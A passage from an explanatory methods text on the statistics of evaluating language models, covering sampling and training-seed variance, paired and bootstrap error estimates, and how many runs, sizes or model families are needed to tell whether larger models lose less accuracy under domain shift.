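A fine-tuned classifier normally gives the same label each time it is run on the same review. A model that writes out its reasoning usually picks each token at random from the probabilities it computes, so it may solve a problem once and fail on the next attempt. The sampling seed determines which tokens it picks.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine finished models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, running each 20 times with different sampling seeds. On two mathematics competitions with 30 and 40 problems, they report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The 15-point figure probably describes a wider measure of spread, because independent answers to 30 problems can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points. Even with a standard deviation of 5 points, a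 single run of each model can't separate two models that are a few points apart. They recommend averaging at least ten runs.

The hardware mattered too. One 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on the 30-problem test varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters.

If a model answers each question once, the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) already includes this noise, so nobody should add it a second time. Wang separates the two parts:

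total variance = variance between questions + variance between answers to the same question

Averaging K answers per question divides the second term by K and leaves the first unchanged. In an example from Miller, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, averaging two answers per question reduces the total variance by a third, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that a difference between two models must be about 11 points to be significant without averaging or pairing, and 2 to 4 points with both.

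Making the model always choose its most probable token removes the noise between its answers to the same question, but it makes the questions differ more from each other. A question that the model answers correctly 60% of the time becomes one that it always gets right, and one at 40% becomes one that it always gets wrong. In one of Miller's examples, the variance between questions triples. Miller advises against this method unless the model will be used that way.

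Asking more questions and sampling more answers per question both reduce sampling noise, because chance affects each answer separately. As Wang points out, the training seed doesn't affect each answer separately. An unlucky training run can shift hundreds of answers in the same direction, as it did for McCoy and colleagues' BERT models.

### Adding the training seed

For the claim about the recipe, each score also contains a deviation that comes from its training run. Let σ_ID and σ_OOD be the standard deviations of true accuracy over runs in the two domains, ρ the correlation between a run's deviations in them, and E the test-sampling error of Δ. If both sizes vary equally and their runs are independent, then

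SE² = E² + 2(σ_ID² + σ_OOD² − 2ρσ_IDσ_OOD)

This example uses invented values of 0.3 points for σ_ID, 1.5 points for σ_OOD and zero for ρ, but a larger spread under shift fits the repeated runs in the previous section. With these values, the seeds contribute 2(0.09 + 2.25), or 4.68 squared points, nearly twice as much as the unpaired test samples. The total is 7.13, and its square root is 2.67 points.

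| Errors included | Standard error of Δ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Test items, unpaired | 1.57 points | −1.1 to 5.1 |
| Test items, paired | 1.14 points | −0.2 to 4.2 |
| Test items, unpaired, and training seeds | 2.67 points | −3.2 to 7.2 |
| Test items, paired, and training seeds | 2.44 points | −2.8 to 6.8 |
| Training seeds only (unlimited test items) | 2.16 points | −2.2 to 6.2 |

The data are compatible with the larger size being anywhere from 3 points less robust to 7 points more robust on average. Pairing removes almost half of the test-sampling variance, but it hardly narrows the interval once the interval accounts for variation between seeds. Even unlimited test sets would leave more than four points of uncertainty on either side.

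The uncertainty in the large model's 4-point advantage on restaurant reviews also depends on whether the claim is about these two trained models or about the recipe. For the two models, the interval is 1.6 to 6.4 points, so the advantage is fairly secure. The interval widens to −0.8 to 8.8 points for the recipe, so another pair of runs could plausibly reverse the result.

Correlation between a run's deviations on film reviews and restaurant reviews makes little difference here. If runs that do well on film reviews also tend to do well on restaurant reviews, the two deviations partly cancel in the drop. With ρ = 0.5, the unpaired total falls from 2.67 to 2.50 points. Even with ρ = 1, it falls only to 2.31, because the spread on film reviews is too small to cancel much of the spread on restaurant reviews. Correlation would matter more if the two spreads were similar.

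Experiments differ on whether training or sampling contributes more. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the training seed. The three runs averaged 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 Greek questions. The model always chose its most probable token, so sampled answers can't explain the spread. The spread was also larger than any effect of training data or recipe that they had measured with single runs.

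Kirouane and Petrocheilos give the sampling error of such a test as ±3.4 points and describe the training variation as roughly twice as large. That description fits the 7.7-point range of the scores, but a range and a margin of error are different measures. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, the standard error is about 1.7 points. The standard deviation over seeds is 4.4 points, about 2.5 times as large, so the training variance is about six times the sampling variance.

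All of this depends on one bad run, which scored about 20 points lower than the other two on logic questions and failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. Three runs are too few to show how often a run turns out this badly.

In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), which adapts models that process images and text, scores varied far more across training seeds than across sampling seeds. The standard deviation over training seeds was 12% to 43% of the average score, while changing the sampling seed moved a trained model's score by at most 0.51 points. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains models on competition mathematics, the two kinds of variation were similar in size. The standard deviation was 0.3 points over three training runs and 0.2 to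 1.2 points over sampling seeds, even though each score already averaged 32 answers per question.

### Counting the test set twice

The σ values in the formula describe the spread in true accuracy, meaning accuracy on an unlimited supply of reviews. The spread that researchers observe across repeated training runs on the same test is larger, because it includes the term v/n in Jordan's formula, which comes from runs getting different individual items right. The sampling error E already covers this term, so adding the observed spread to E counts it twice.

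Suppose the company repeated its small model's training many times and the runs were calibrated as a group. With a 12% error rate on 2,000 film reviews, v/n alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.55 points. The observed spread could therefore hardly be as small as 0.3 points, and would be about √(0.3² + 0.55²), or 0.62 points. If the same approximation held for restaurant reviews, using the observed spreads for all four scores would raise the standard error of Δ from 2.67 to 2.93 points.

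The mistake is modest in this example but can be large when runs are nearly equal in quality, as BERT Base's were in Jordan's paraphrase experiment. Kirouane and Petrocheilos' result would still hold after the correction. If the sampling error is 1.7 points, removing all of it from the observed spread still leaves about 4 points.

### Why one run cannot supply its own seed variance

A single score is the sum of the training recipe's average accuracy, the luck of the run and the luck of the test sample. A large test removes most of the sampling luck, but one score isn't enough to separate the recipe's average from the luck of the run. Nor can one run be used to estimate the variance between runs, because the usual formula divides by the number of runs minus one, which is zero. Training one small and one large model doesn't help, because the difference between their scores also includes the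 effect of size, which is what the comparison is meant to measure.

A significance test over test items doesn't solve this problem either, because it can detect a real difference between two models trained with the same recipe. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. On one question-answering benchmark, significant differences between such pairs were more common than chance would produce. On HellaSwag they were rarer than chance would produce, so the importance of the seed varies by benchmark.

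Researchers with one run per size can only estimate seed variance indirectly. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, estimate it from how much a model's score fluctuates over the last few checkpoints of the same run. To check this method, they trained ten models of 1 billion parameters with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Across tests, the fluctuation between checkpoints predicted the spread from starting weights well (R² = 0.82) and the spread from data order slightly better (R² = 0.86).

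These correlations show that the fluctuation between checkpoints can identify noisy tests, but not that it equals the spread between full runs. That spread could easily be larger, because the last checkpoints share nearly all their training. Heineman and colleagues checked these correlations at only one model size and didn't compare familiar and unfamiliar domains.

Other researchers' repeated runs can also provide an estimate of the variance, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues against using an estimate from a different model or set of tasks, because the variance depends on the combination of model, tasks and test setup. BERT Base's standard deviation would have been an adequate substitute for BERT Large's on MultiNLI, but about ten times too small in Jordan's paraphrase experiment.

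A borrowed estimate of seed variance is fair if it comes from the same size of model, nearly the same recipe and a similar shift, and if someone has removed the variance due to the finite test set. Few published estimates meet all these conditions. The others can still show how large the seed variance would have to be to change a conclusion. With 2,000 reviews per test, the company's 2-point difference isn't significant even without any seed variance. With 20,000 reviews per test, the same difference between unpaired scores would be significant if σ_OOD were below about 0.55 points and σ_ID were still 0.3. The company could then judge whether its fine-tuning is likely to be that stable on restaurant reviews.

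Even a few repeated runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. For Kirouane and Petrocheilos' three runs, its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

### Resampling runs and items together

Sellam and colleagues pretrained BERT Base 25 times, changing the starting weights and the order of the training data, and released the resulting models as MultiBERTs. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. They also proposed a method called the Multi-Bootstrap, which estimates the error from training seeds and test items together. To compare two sizes with several runs each, it works as follows:

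1. Draw runs of each size at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set. Some runs will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw test items in the same way, and use the same items for both sizes.
3. Average the scores of each size over the drawn runs and items, and record the difference.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times. The spread of the recorded differences estimates the total error.

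This procedure pairs the items but not the runs. Sellam and colleagues pair runs only when both versions of a model start from the same pretrained weights, for example when one has had extra training. A small and a large model can't start from the same weights, so the method draws their runs separately and assumes the random variation between runs is independent across the two models. To compare drops, one would use the same drawn runs for both domains, which preserves any correlation between a run's ID and OOD scores.

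Sellam and colleagues demonstrated the method on gender bias. Their models had to work out whom a pronoun refers to in sentences about 60 occupations. The bias score was the correlation between a model's preference for male or female pronouns and the share of men and women in each occupation. For ordinary BERT Base, the score ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed.

They then tried to reduce the bias by using training data with the pronouns swapped. Models that received this data only in a short additional stage of training had an average bias score of 0.256, and models that received it from the beginning averaged 0.192.

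| What the method resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Pretraining runs only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

A p-value is small when chance alone would seldom produce such a result. The advantage of full training looks well established if the test counts only the variation between runs. When the test also counts the variation between occupations, the advantage could easily be due to chance, even though each method had 25 pretraining runs, because 60 occupations were too few.

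The Multi-Bootstrap can't estimate variation from training in a comparison of single runs, because if a size has only one run, every draw returns that run. For a comparison with a published model that has only one run, Sellam and colleagues recommend reporting where its score falls among the scores of the other model's repeated runs. They warn that this supports no conclusion about the published model's variance. MultiBERTs contains only one size, so a comparison with the published BERT Large would have this limitation.

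### From one target domain to domains in general

So far, Δ has concerned film and restaurant reviews. A claim that larger models lose less accuracy under domain shift in general has a further source of error, because the benefit of size may differ between domains. In Miller's terms, each target domain is a cluster, so all the restaurant reviews in a test come from one cluster, however many there are.

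If the true difference between the drops varies over target domains with standard deviation τ, a study with one target domain has to add τ² to the variance of its estimate. With τ = 2 points, the standard error in the paired example rises from 2.44 to 3.16 points, and the interval runs from −4.2 to 8.2. A study can't estimate τ from one target domain, for the same reason that it can't estimate the seed variance from one run.

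Hendrycks and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of the difference in robustness between BERT Large and BERT Base. Averaged over both directions of each pair of datasets, BERT Large dropped more than BERT Base by 0.45 points for film reviews, 0.25 for captions, 5.85 for news sentences and 0.05 for news questions. The mean difference is 1.65 points, with a standard error of 1.4 based on the spread between the four pairs. With only four values, a 95% interval needs a multiplier of 3.18 instead of 1.96, so it runs from −2.8 to 6.1. On average, BERT Large could be several points less robust than BERT Base, or somewhat more robust.

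The interval is approximate, since one pair dominates it and the tasks use different kinds of scores. It includes some of the variation from fine-tuning, because Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned separate models for each source dataset. But all these models started from one pretrained BERT Base and one pretrained BERT Large. If either was unusually robust or fragile for its size, that could affect all four differences without showing up in their spread.

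## What more sizes, families and seeds add

In the company's example, the large model's drop was 2 points smaller than the small one's, but training variation alone made this difference uncertain by more than 4 points either way. More training runs reduce this uncertainty. A researcher can train the same two sizes again, train sizes between them, or repeat the comparison in other model families. These designs differ in cost and in the claims they support.

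### More seeds at two sizes

Let σ be the standard deviation of the drop over training runs of one size. With the spreads assumed earlier, 0.3 points on film reviews and 1.5 on restaurant reviews, σ is √(0.3² + 1.5²), or 1.53 points. If a researcher trains each size n times, each average drop has a variance of σ²/n, and the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

SE = σ√(2/n)

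The difference is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 SE from zero. Estimates scatter around the true difference δ, and 80% of them lie above δ − 0.84 SE. For a significant result 80% of the time, δ − 0.84 SE must therefore equal at least 1.96 SE, which gives

n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

| True difference between the drops | Runs per size for σ = 1.53 |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 37 |
| 2 points | 10 |
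| 5 points | 2 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed, and so does doubling σ. With one run per size, a researcher who knew σ exactly would still detect a true 2-point difference only about 15% of the time. The observed gap would have to reach 4.2 points to be significant, so a significant result in the right direction would be at least twice the true difference.

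The formula is too optimistic when n is small, because it treats σ as known. A researcher who estimates σ from two runs of each size needs a multiplier of 4.30 instead of 1.96, and would detect a 5-point difference only about 44% of the time. With three runs of each size, this rises to about 84%.

The formula also leaves out sampling error from the choice of test items. More runs average out random variation in training, but every run is evaluated on the same items. If none of the paired test-sampling error averaged out, ten runs per size would detect a 2-point difference about 32% of the time with 2,000 reviews per test, and 73% of the time with 20,000.

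Kirouane and Petrocheilos applied the same formula to their Greek fine-tuning experiments, with σ at 4.4 points and a 90% chance of detection. They would have needed about 11 runs per configuration to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points, but they lacked the resources for either. Because they estimated σ from three runs, the interval around it is wide, and the larger effect might require anything from 3 runs to about 400.

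Pretraining that many models takes a lot of compute. Heineman and colleagues used 23,000 GPU-hours to train their 20 models of 1 billion parameters, or about 1,150 each. Ten such runs, plus ten of a model four times as large on the same amount of text, would take roughly 57,500 GPU-hours. Fine-tuning takes much less, but repeating only the fine-tuning supports claims only about the particular pretrained models used.

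Comparing two recipes at one size takes fewer runs than comparing two sizes, because both recipes can use the same seed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether training first on artificial bracket sequences helps a model with 3 billion parameters. The ordinary model averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 with three different seeds, and the gains within each seed were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so comparing the recipes within each seed cancelled most of the seed's effect. Models of different sizes can't share starting weights, so a size comparison has to average over several seeds.

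Models of different sizes can be trained on the same data in the same order, and keeping that order fixed probably hides little of the variation between runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model five times under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the weights changed, and 0.0072 when only the order changed. Five runs per condition are too few to rank these values, and the loss was measured without a domain shift.

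### When runs fall into two groups

The power formula assumes that scores cluster around their average. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, using 80 seeds per configuration. The training examples fitted both a rule of English grammar and a simpler rule based on word order, but the two rules gave different answers on the test sentences. Three-layer models clustered around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. Comparing one run of each could therefore make the six-layer model look about 30 points better or 70 points worse.

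The apparent trend over sizes also depended on the seed. Zhao and colleagues trained models to count or add, then tested them on longer sequences than those in training. With some seeds, accuracy jumped suddenly at one size, while with others it rose smoothly. On the counting task, average accuracy across all runs fell as models grew over part of the size range, although the average among successful runs did not.

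If runs either succeed or fail, it makes more sense to compare the success rates p₁ and p₂. The number of runs per size is then approximately

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)²[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 70% one takes about 90 runs per model size. If successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 10%, average accuracy at those two rates differs by 16 points. Even a difference that large would be hard to establish with a handful of runs. Researchers should report the success rate and the accuracy of successful runs separately.

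### One run at each of several sizes

Instead of repeating two sizes, a researcher can train several sizes once and fit a line to the drops:

drop = α + β log₂ N

Here N is the number of parameters and β is the change in the drop each time the size doubles. If every doubling changes the drop by the same amount, the scatter around the fitted line comes from run noise and test-sampling error, so we can estimate that error from one run at each size. With k sizes, the estimated variance is the sum of the squared distances from the line divided by k − 2.

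The table compares designs that cover a 16-fold range of model sizes, with σ = 1.53 and very large tests. Training compute is given as a multiple of the smallest run's, and is proportional to model size if all models train on the same amount of text, as assumed here.

| Design | Cost | Standard error of the difference between smallest and largest | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
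| Two sizes, one run each | 17 | 2.16 points | Unknown without an outside estimate of σ |
| Five sizes, one run each | 31 | 1.94 points | 6.2 points |
| Nine sizes, one run each | 52 | 1.58 points | 3.7 points |
| Five sizes, two runs each | 62 | 1.37 points | 3.2 points |
| Two sizes, five runs each | 85 | 0.97 points | 2.2 points |

Three extra sizes hardly make the estimate more precise. Their main benefit is that they make it possible to estimate its error, though only roughly, because there are just three degrees of freedom. Five runs at each end give the most precise estimate, but they require the most compute and provide no data on the sizes in between.

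A short series of models may establish little about the effect of size. In a line fitted to Calderon and colleagues' four DeBERTa models on the original Wikipedia questions, the average drop decreases by 0.24 points per doubling of size, but the 95% interval runs from a decrease of 0.96 to an increase of 0.47.

A test based on the order of the results needs no estimate of σ. If size had no effect and every order were equally likely, the probability that each larger model would lose less than the one before would be 1/120, or 0.8%, with five sizes. It would be 2/120 if the researcher would have accepted a trend in either direction. With three sizes, the probability of a perfect order in the predicted direction would be 1/6, so finding one is weak evidence that size matters.

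This calculation fails if some models' results are noisier than others'. Suppose size has no effect on the average drop, but the largest model's results vary far more than the rest. Its drop will then usually be the smallest or the largest of the five, with equal probability. The other four fall in the required order one time in 24, so the probability of a perfect order is nearly 1/48 instead of 1/120.

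Curved trends cause a different error. If the drop shrinks quickly at first and then levels off, the residuals from a straight-line fit include curvature as well as noise, so the estimate of σ is too high and a real effect may look insignificant. A V-shaped relation, like the one Yuan and colleagues found between ID and OOD scores, can give a slope near zero and drops that don't follow the order of model size, even when size has a large effect.

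Tuning the training settings at only one model size may cause the most serious problem. If the settings suit the largest model and become less suitable as models get smaller, the drops could be perfectly ordered by size even if size had no direct effect on them. The scatter around the line would be small, so it wouldn't reveal the problem. Repeating the runs wouldn't help, because the mismatch would be the same in every run at a given size.

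The training recipe cannot always stay the same across model sizes. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested whether showing a model each document's web address helps it learn. They trained models with 0.6, 1.6, 3 and 8 billion parameters, once per condition. The three smaller sizes used the same settings and 160 billion tokens. The largest used a lower learning rate because training was unstable, and 80 billion tokens because resources were limited. The method seemed to help the larger models more, but Gao and colleagues called the trend noisy and the observation qualitative. A line through all four sizes would mix the effect of size with the effects of the lower learning rate and smaller number of tokens.

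### More test domains and more families

Testing the same models on more domains takes very little compute, but it doesn't add training runs. Hendrycks and colleagues measured twelve shifts between four kinds of restaurant reviews using only four fine-tuned models of each size. The table gives BERT Base's drop in performance minus BERT Large's, so a positive number means the larger model's performance dropped less.

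| Trained on | Tested on American | Chinese | Italian | Japanese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | – | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Chinese | 2.6 | – | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Italian | −1.4 | 0.2 | – | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Japanese | −1.0 | −1.8 | −0.4 | – | −1.1 |

The results cluster by training run. BERT Large lost less than BERT Base in all three shifts from Chinese restaurants and more in all three from Japanese ones. One reason is that the three drops from each cuisine are measured from the same ID scores. BERT Large happened to score 1.2 points higher than BERT Base on Japanese restaurants, which increased its drop relative to BERT Base's in all three shifts.

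The average difference over all twelve shifts is −0.07 points. Treating the shifts as independent gives a 95% interval of −0.9 to 0.7 points. Using the four row averages as the observations instead gives −2.0 to 1.9, which is more than twice as wide. Differences within a row correlate at about 0.7, so the twelve shifts contain about as much information as five independent ones, according to the formula for clustered data. Even the wider interval does not include variation from pretraining.

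Comparing sizes in several independently trained families is closer to real replication. If size had no effect and either model were equally likely to appear more robust in each family, the larger model would appear more robust in all of five families with a probability of 1/32, or about 3%. A researcher who didn't predict the direction would need six families for the same probability, because agreement in either direction would count.

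Whether to add families or seeds depends on the claim. Suppose the true effect of size varies between families with a standard deviation of 2 points, σ is 1.53, and the budget allows 16 runs.

| Design | Standard error for this recipe | Standard error for families in general |
|---|---|---|
| One family, eight runs per size | 0.77 points | 2.14 points |
| Eight families, one run per size | Recipe's own effect not estimated separately | 1.04 points |

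A developer choosing the size of its next model should train with its own recipe several times, using different seeds. Someone asking whether larger language models are generally more robust learns more from single-run comparisons in eight model families than from repeated runs in one.

Model families trained independently can still share influences that affect their results. If most developers train their larger models on more text, the larger model may do better in every family because of the extra text. Families may also share web pages in their pretraining data, and a flaw in a shared test affects them all. Models that different groups fine-tune from the same pretrained weights count as one family.

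Results so far differ between released model families. In Xu and colleagues' comparison of English with low-resource languages, the largest model's advantage over the smallest was −3.3 points for Gemma 2, 21.5 for Gemma 3 and 19.0 for GPT-OSS. The average is 12.4 points, but with only three families, its 95% interval runs from −21.5 to 46.3.

### Cheaper substitutes for full runs

Adding seeds takes less compute for small models than for large ones. If a large run takes 16 times as much compute as a small one and both sizes have the same σ, the most efficient split is four small runs (√16) for each large one. Twelve small runs and three large ones give a standard error of 0.99 points and use as much compute as 60 small runs. Five runs of each size give a standard error of 0.97 points but use as much compute as 85 small runs.

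The saving depends on both model sizes having the same spread across seeds. If the large model's σ were twice the small one's, the true standard error of the cheaper design would be 1.8 points, but a calculation that pools all 15 runs would typically give about 1.2. In the repeated Pythia runs by van der Wal and colleagues, both outliers occurred at 410 million parameters, the largest size, so running seeds only at the four smaller sizes would not have revealed them.

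The spread across seeds can grow or shrink as models get larger. In the grammar experiment, the two groups appeared at the larger size. The opposite happened when Zhao and colleagues continued training Qwen2.5 models on news articles and multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the data, some of the models with 0.5 billion parameters scored near 0% because they failed to give valid answers, while the rest scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. All the models with 1.5 billion parameters scored around or above 25%. Estimating the spread at the larger size from seeds at the smaller one would have greatly overstated it.

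For that experiment, they took a pretrained model, replaced the weights of its last attention layer and output layer with random ones, and trained the whole model further, 80 times per setting. Many runs are feasible this way because the pretraining isn't repeated, but the spread of their results may not match that of complete runs. The copies share nearly all their starting weights, which could make them too similar, like the late-branching runs in Jordan's experiment. Removing trained layers also disrupts the model in a way that ordinary training doesn't.

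Developers who save several checkpoints can average the checkpoints' scores without further training. Heineman and colleagues tested whether this makes small experiments more reliable. Using 25 training corpora, they checked how often a pair of 60-million-parameter models ranked two corpora in the same order as a pair of 1-billion-parameter models. Averaging scores over the last checkpoints at both sizes raised agreement from 68.9% to 71.3% on the average of 30 tests.

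Averaging checkpoint scores helps only a little because it removes only the fluctuation within a run. If that fluctuation had a standard deviation of 0.5 points and contributed to the 1.5-point spread on restaurant reviews, averaging 20 independent checkpoint scores would reduce the spread to about 1.4 points, and the number of runs per size needed to detect a 2-point difference would fall from ten to nine.

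Checkpoint fluctuation is also an uncertain estimate of seed variance. In the 3-billion-parameter experiment with bracket sequences, the standard deviation was 0.5 points across checkpoints and about 0.25 across the three seeds. But with only three seeds, the 95% interval for the seed standard deviation is 0.13 to 1.6 points, so the true value could be smaller or larger than the checkpoint fluctuation.

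Replacing accuracy with loss can help more. Heineman and colleagues measured the signal-to-noise ratio of tests by dividing the spread of scores across models by the fluctuation over late checkpoints. Switching from the usual scores to the loss on the correct answer, in bits per byte, raised this ratio from 10.0 to 31.5 for the 30-test average and from 2.0 to 41.8 for a set of short programming problems. It also raised the agreement between corpus rankings from 150-million-parameter and 1-billion-parameter models from 77.0% to 83.7%.

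A more precise measurement of loss may still give the wrong answer about accuracy. Gao and colleagues compared an ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens with a model that used web addresses and trained on 160 billion. The ordinary model had lower perplexity (a measure derived from loss), 12.9 against 13.3, but both averaged 56.7% on ten tests. Using loss also doesn't always remove the split between runs. Zhao and colleagues found that the small Qwen models fell into two groups on exam questions by loss as well as by accuracy. Loss is therefore most useful as a second measurement alongside accuracy. None of these tests of substitutes for accuracy compared the drop under domain shift across model sizes.

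### Reading a difference between drops

The table below applies these calculations to observed gaps of 1, 3, 5 and 10 points. A gap is the smaller model's drop minus the larger one's or, for five sizes, the difference between the ends of the fitted line over a 16-fold range of model size. "Clear" means significant at the 5% level. The rows for two sizes with one run each assume that σ comes from a reliable outside source, and all other rows assume that the runs themselves give the stated σ.

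| Design | σ | Gap needed | 1 point | 3 points | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sizes, one run each | 0.5 | 1.4 | Unclear | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| Two sizes, one run each | 1.5 | 4.2 | Unclear | Unclear | Clear | Clear |
| Two sizes, one run each | 5 | 13.9 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Five sizes, one run each | 0.5 | 2.0 | Unclear | Clear | Clear | Clear |
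| Five sizes, one run each | 1.5 | 6.0 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Clear |
| Five sizes, one run each | 5 | 20.1 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Two sizes, three runs each | 0.5 | 1.1 | Unclear | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| Two sizes, three runs each | 1.5 | 3.4 | Unclear | Unclear | Clear | Clear |
| Two sizes, three runs each | 5 | 11.3 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Two sizes, ten runs each | 0.5 | 0.5 | Clear | Clear | Clear | Clear |
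| Two sizes, ten runs each | 1.5 | 1.4 | Unclear | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| Two sizes, ten runs each | 5 | 4.7 | Unclear | Unclear | Clear | Clear |

These thresholds ignore test-sampling error. With 2,000 reviews per test, a gap between two single runs has to exceed about 2.2 points even to support a claim about those two models. The thresholds also don't apply if the runs fall into two groups.

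An unclear gap doesn't show that size has no effect. To say that any effect is small, a researcher needs an interval that excludes large effects in both directions. With ten runs per size and a σ of 0.5, this would be possible because the interval would extend only half a point on either side of the gap.

| Result | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| Unclear gap, any design | "These runs do not show whether the larger size loses more or less accuracy." |
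| One run per size, σ unknown, gap larger than test-sampling error explains | "This large model lost less accuracy than this small one." |
| Clear gap, one run per size, σ from elsewhere | "The gap is larger than training variation would explain, if σ is no larger than assumed." |
| Clear gap, five sizes | "With this recipe, the drop shrinks with size over this range, assuming a straight trend and equal noise." |
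| Clear gap, repeated runs | "With this recipe, the larger size loses less accuracy on average in this target domain." |
| Same direction in six or more independently trained families | "The larger models in these families tend to lose less accuracy on these tests." |
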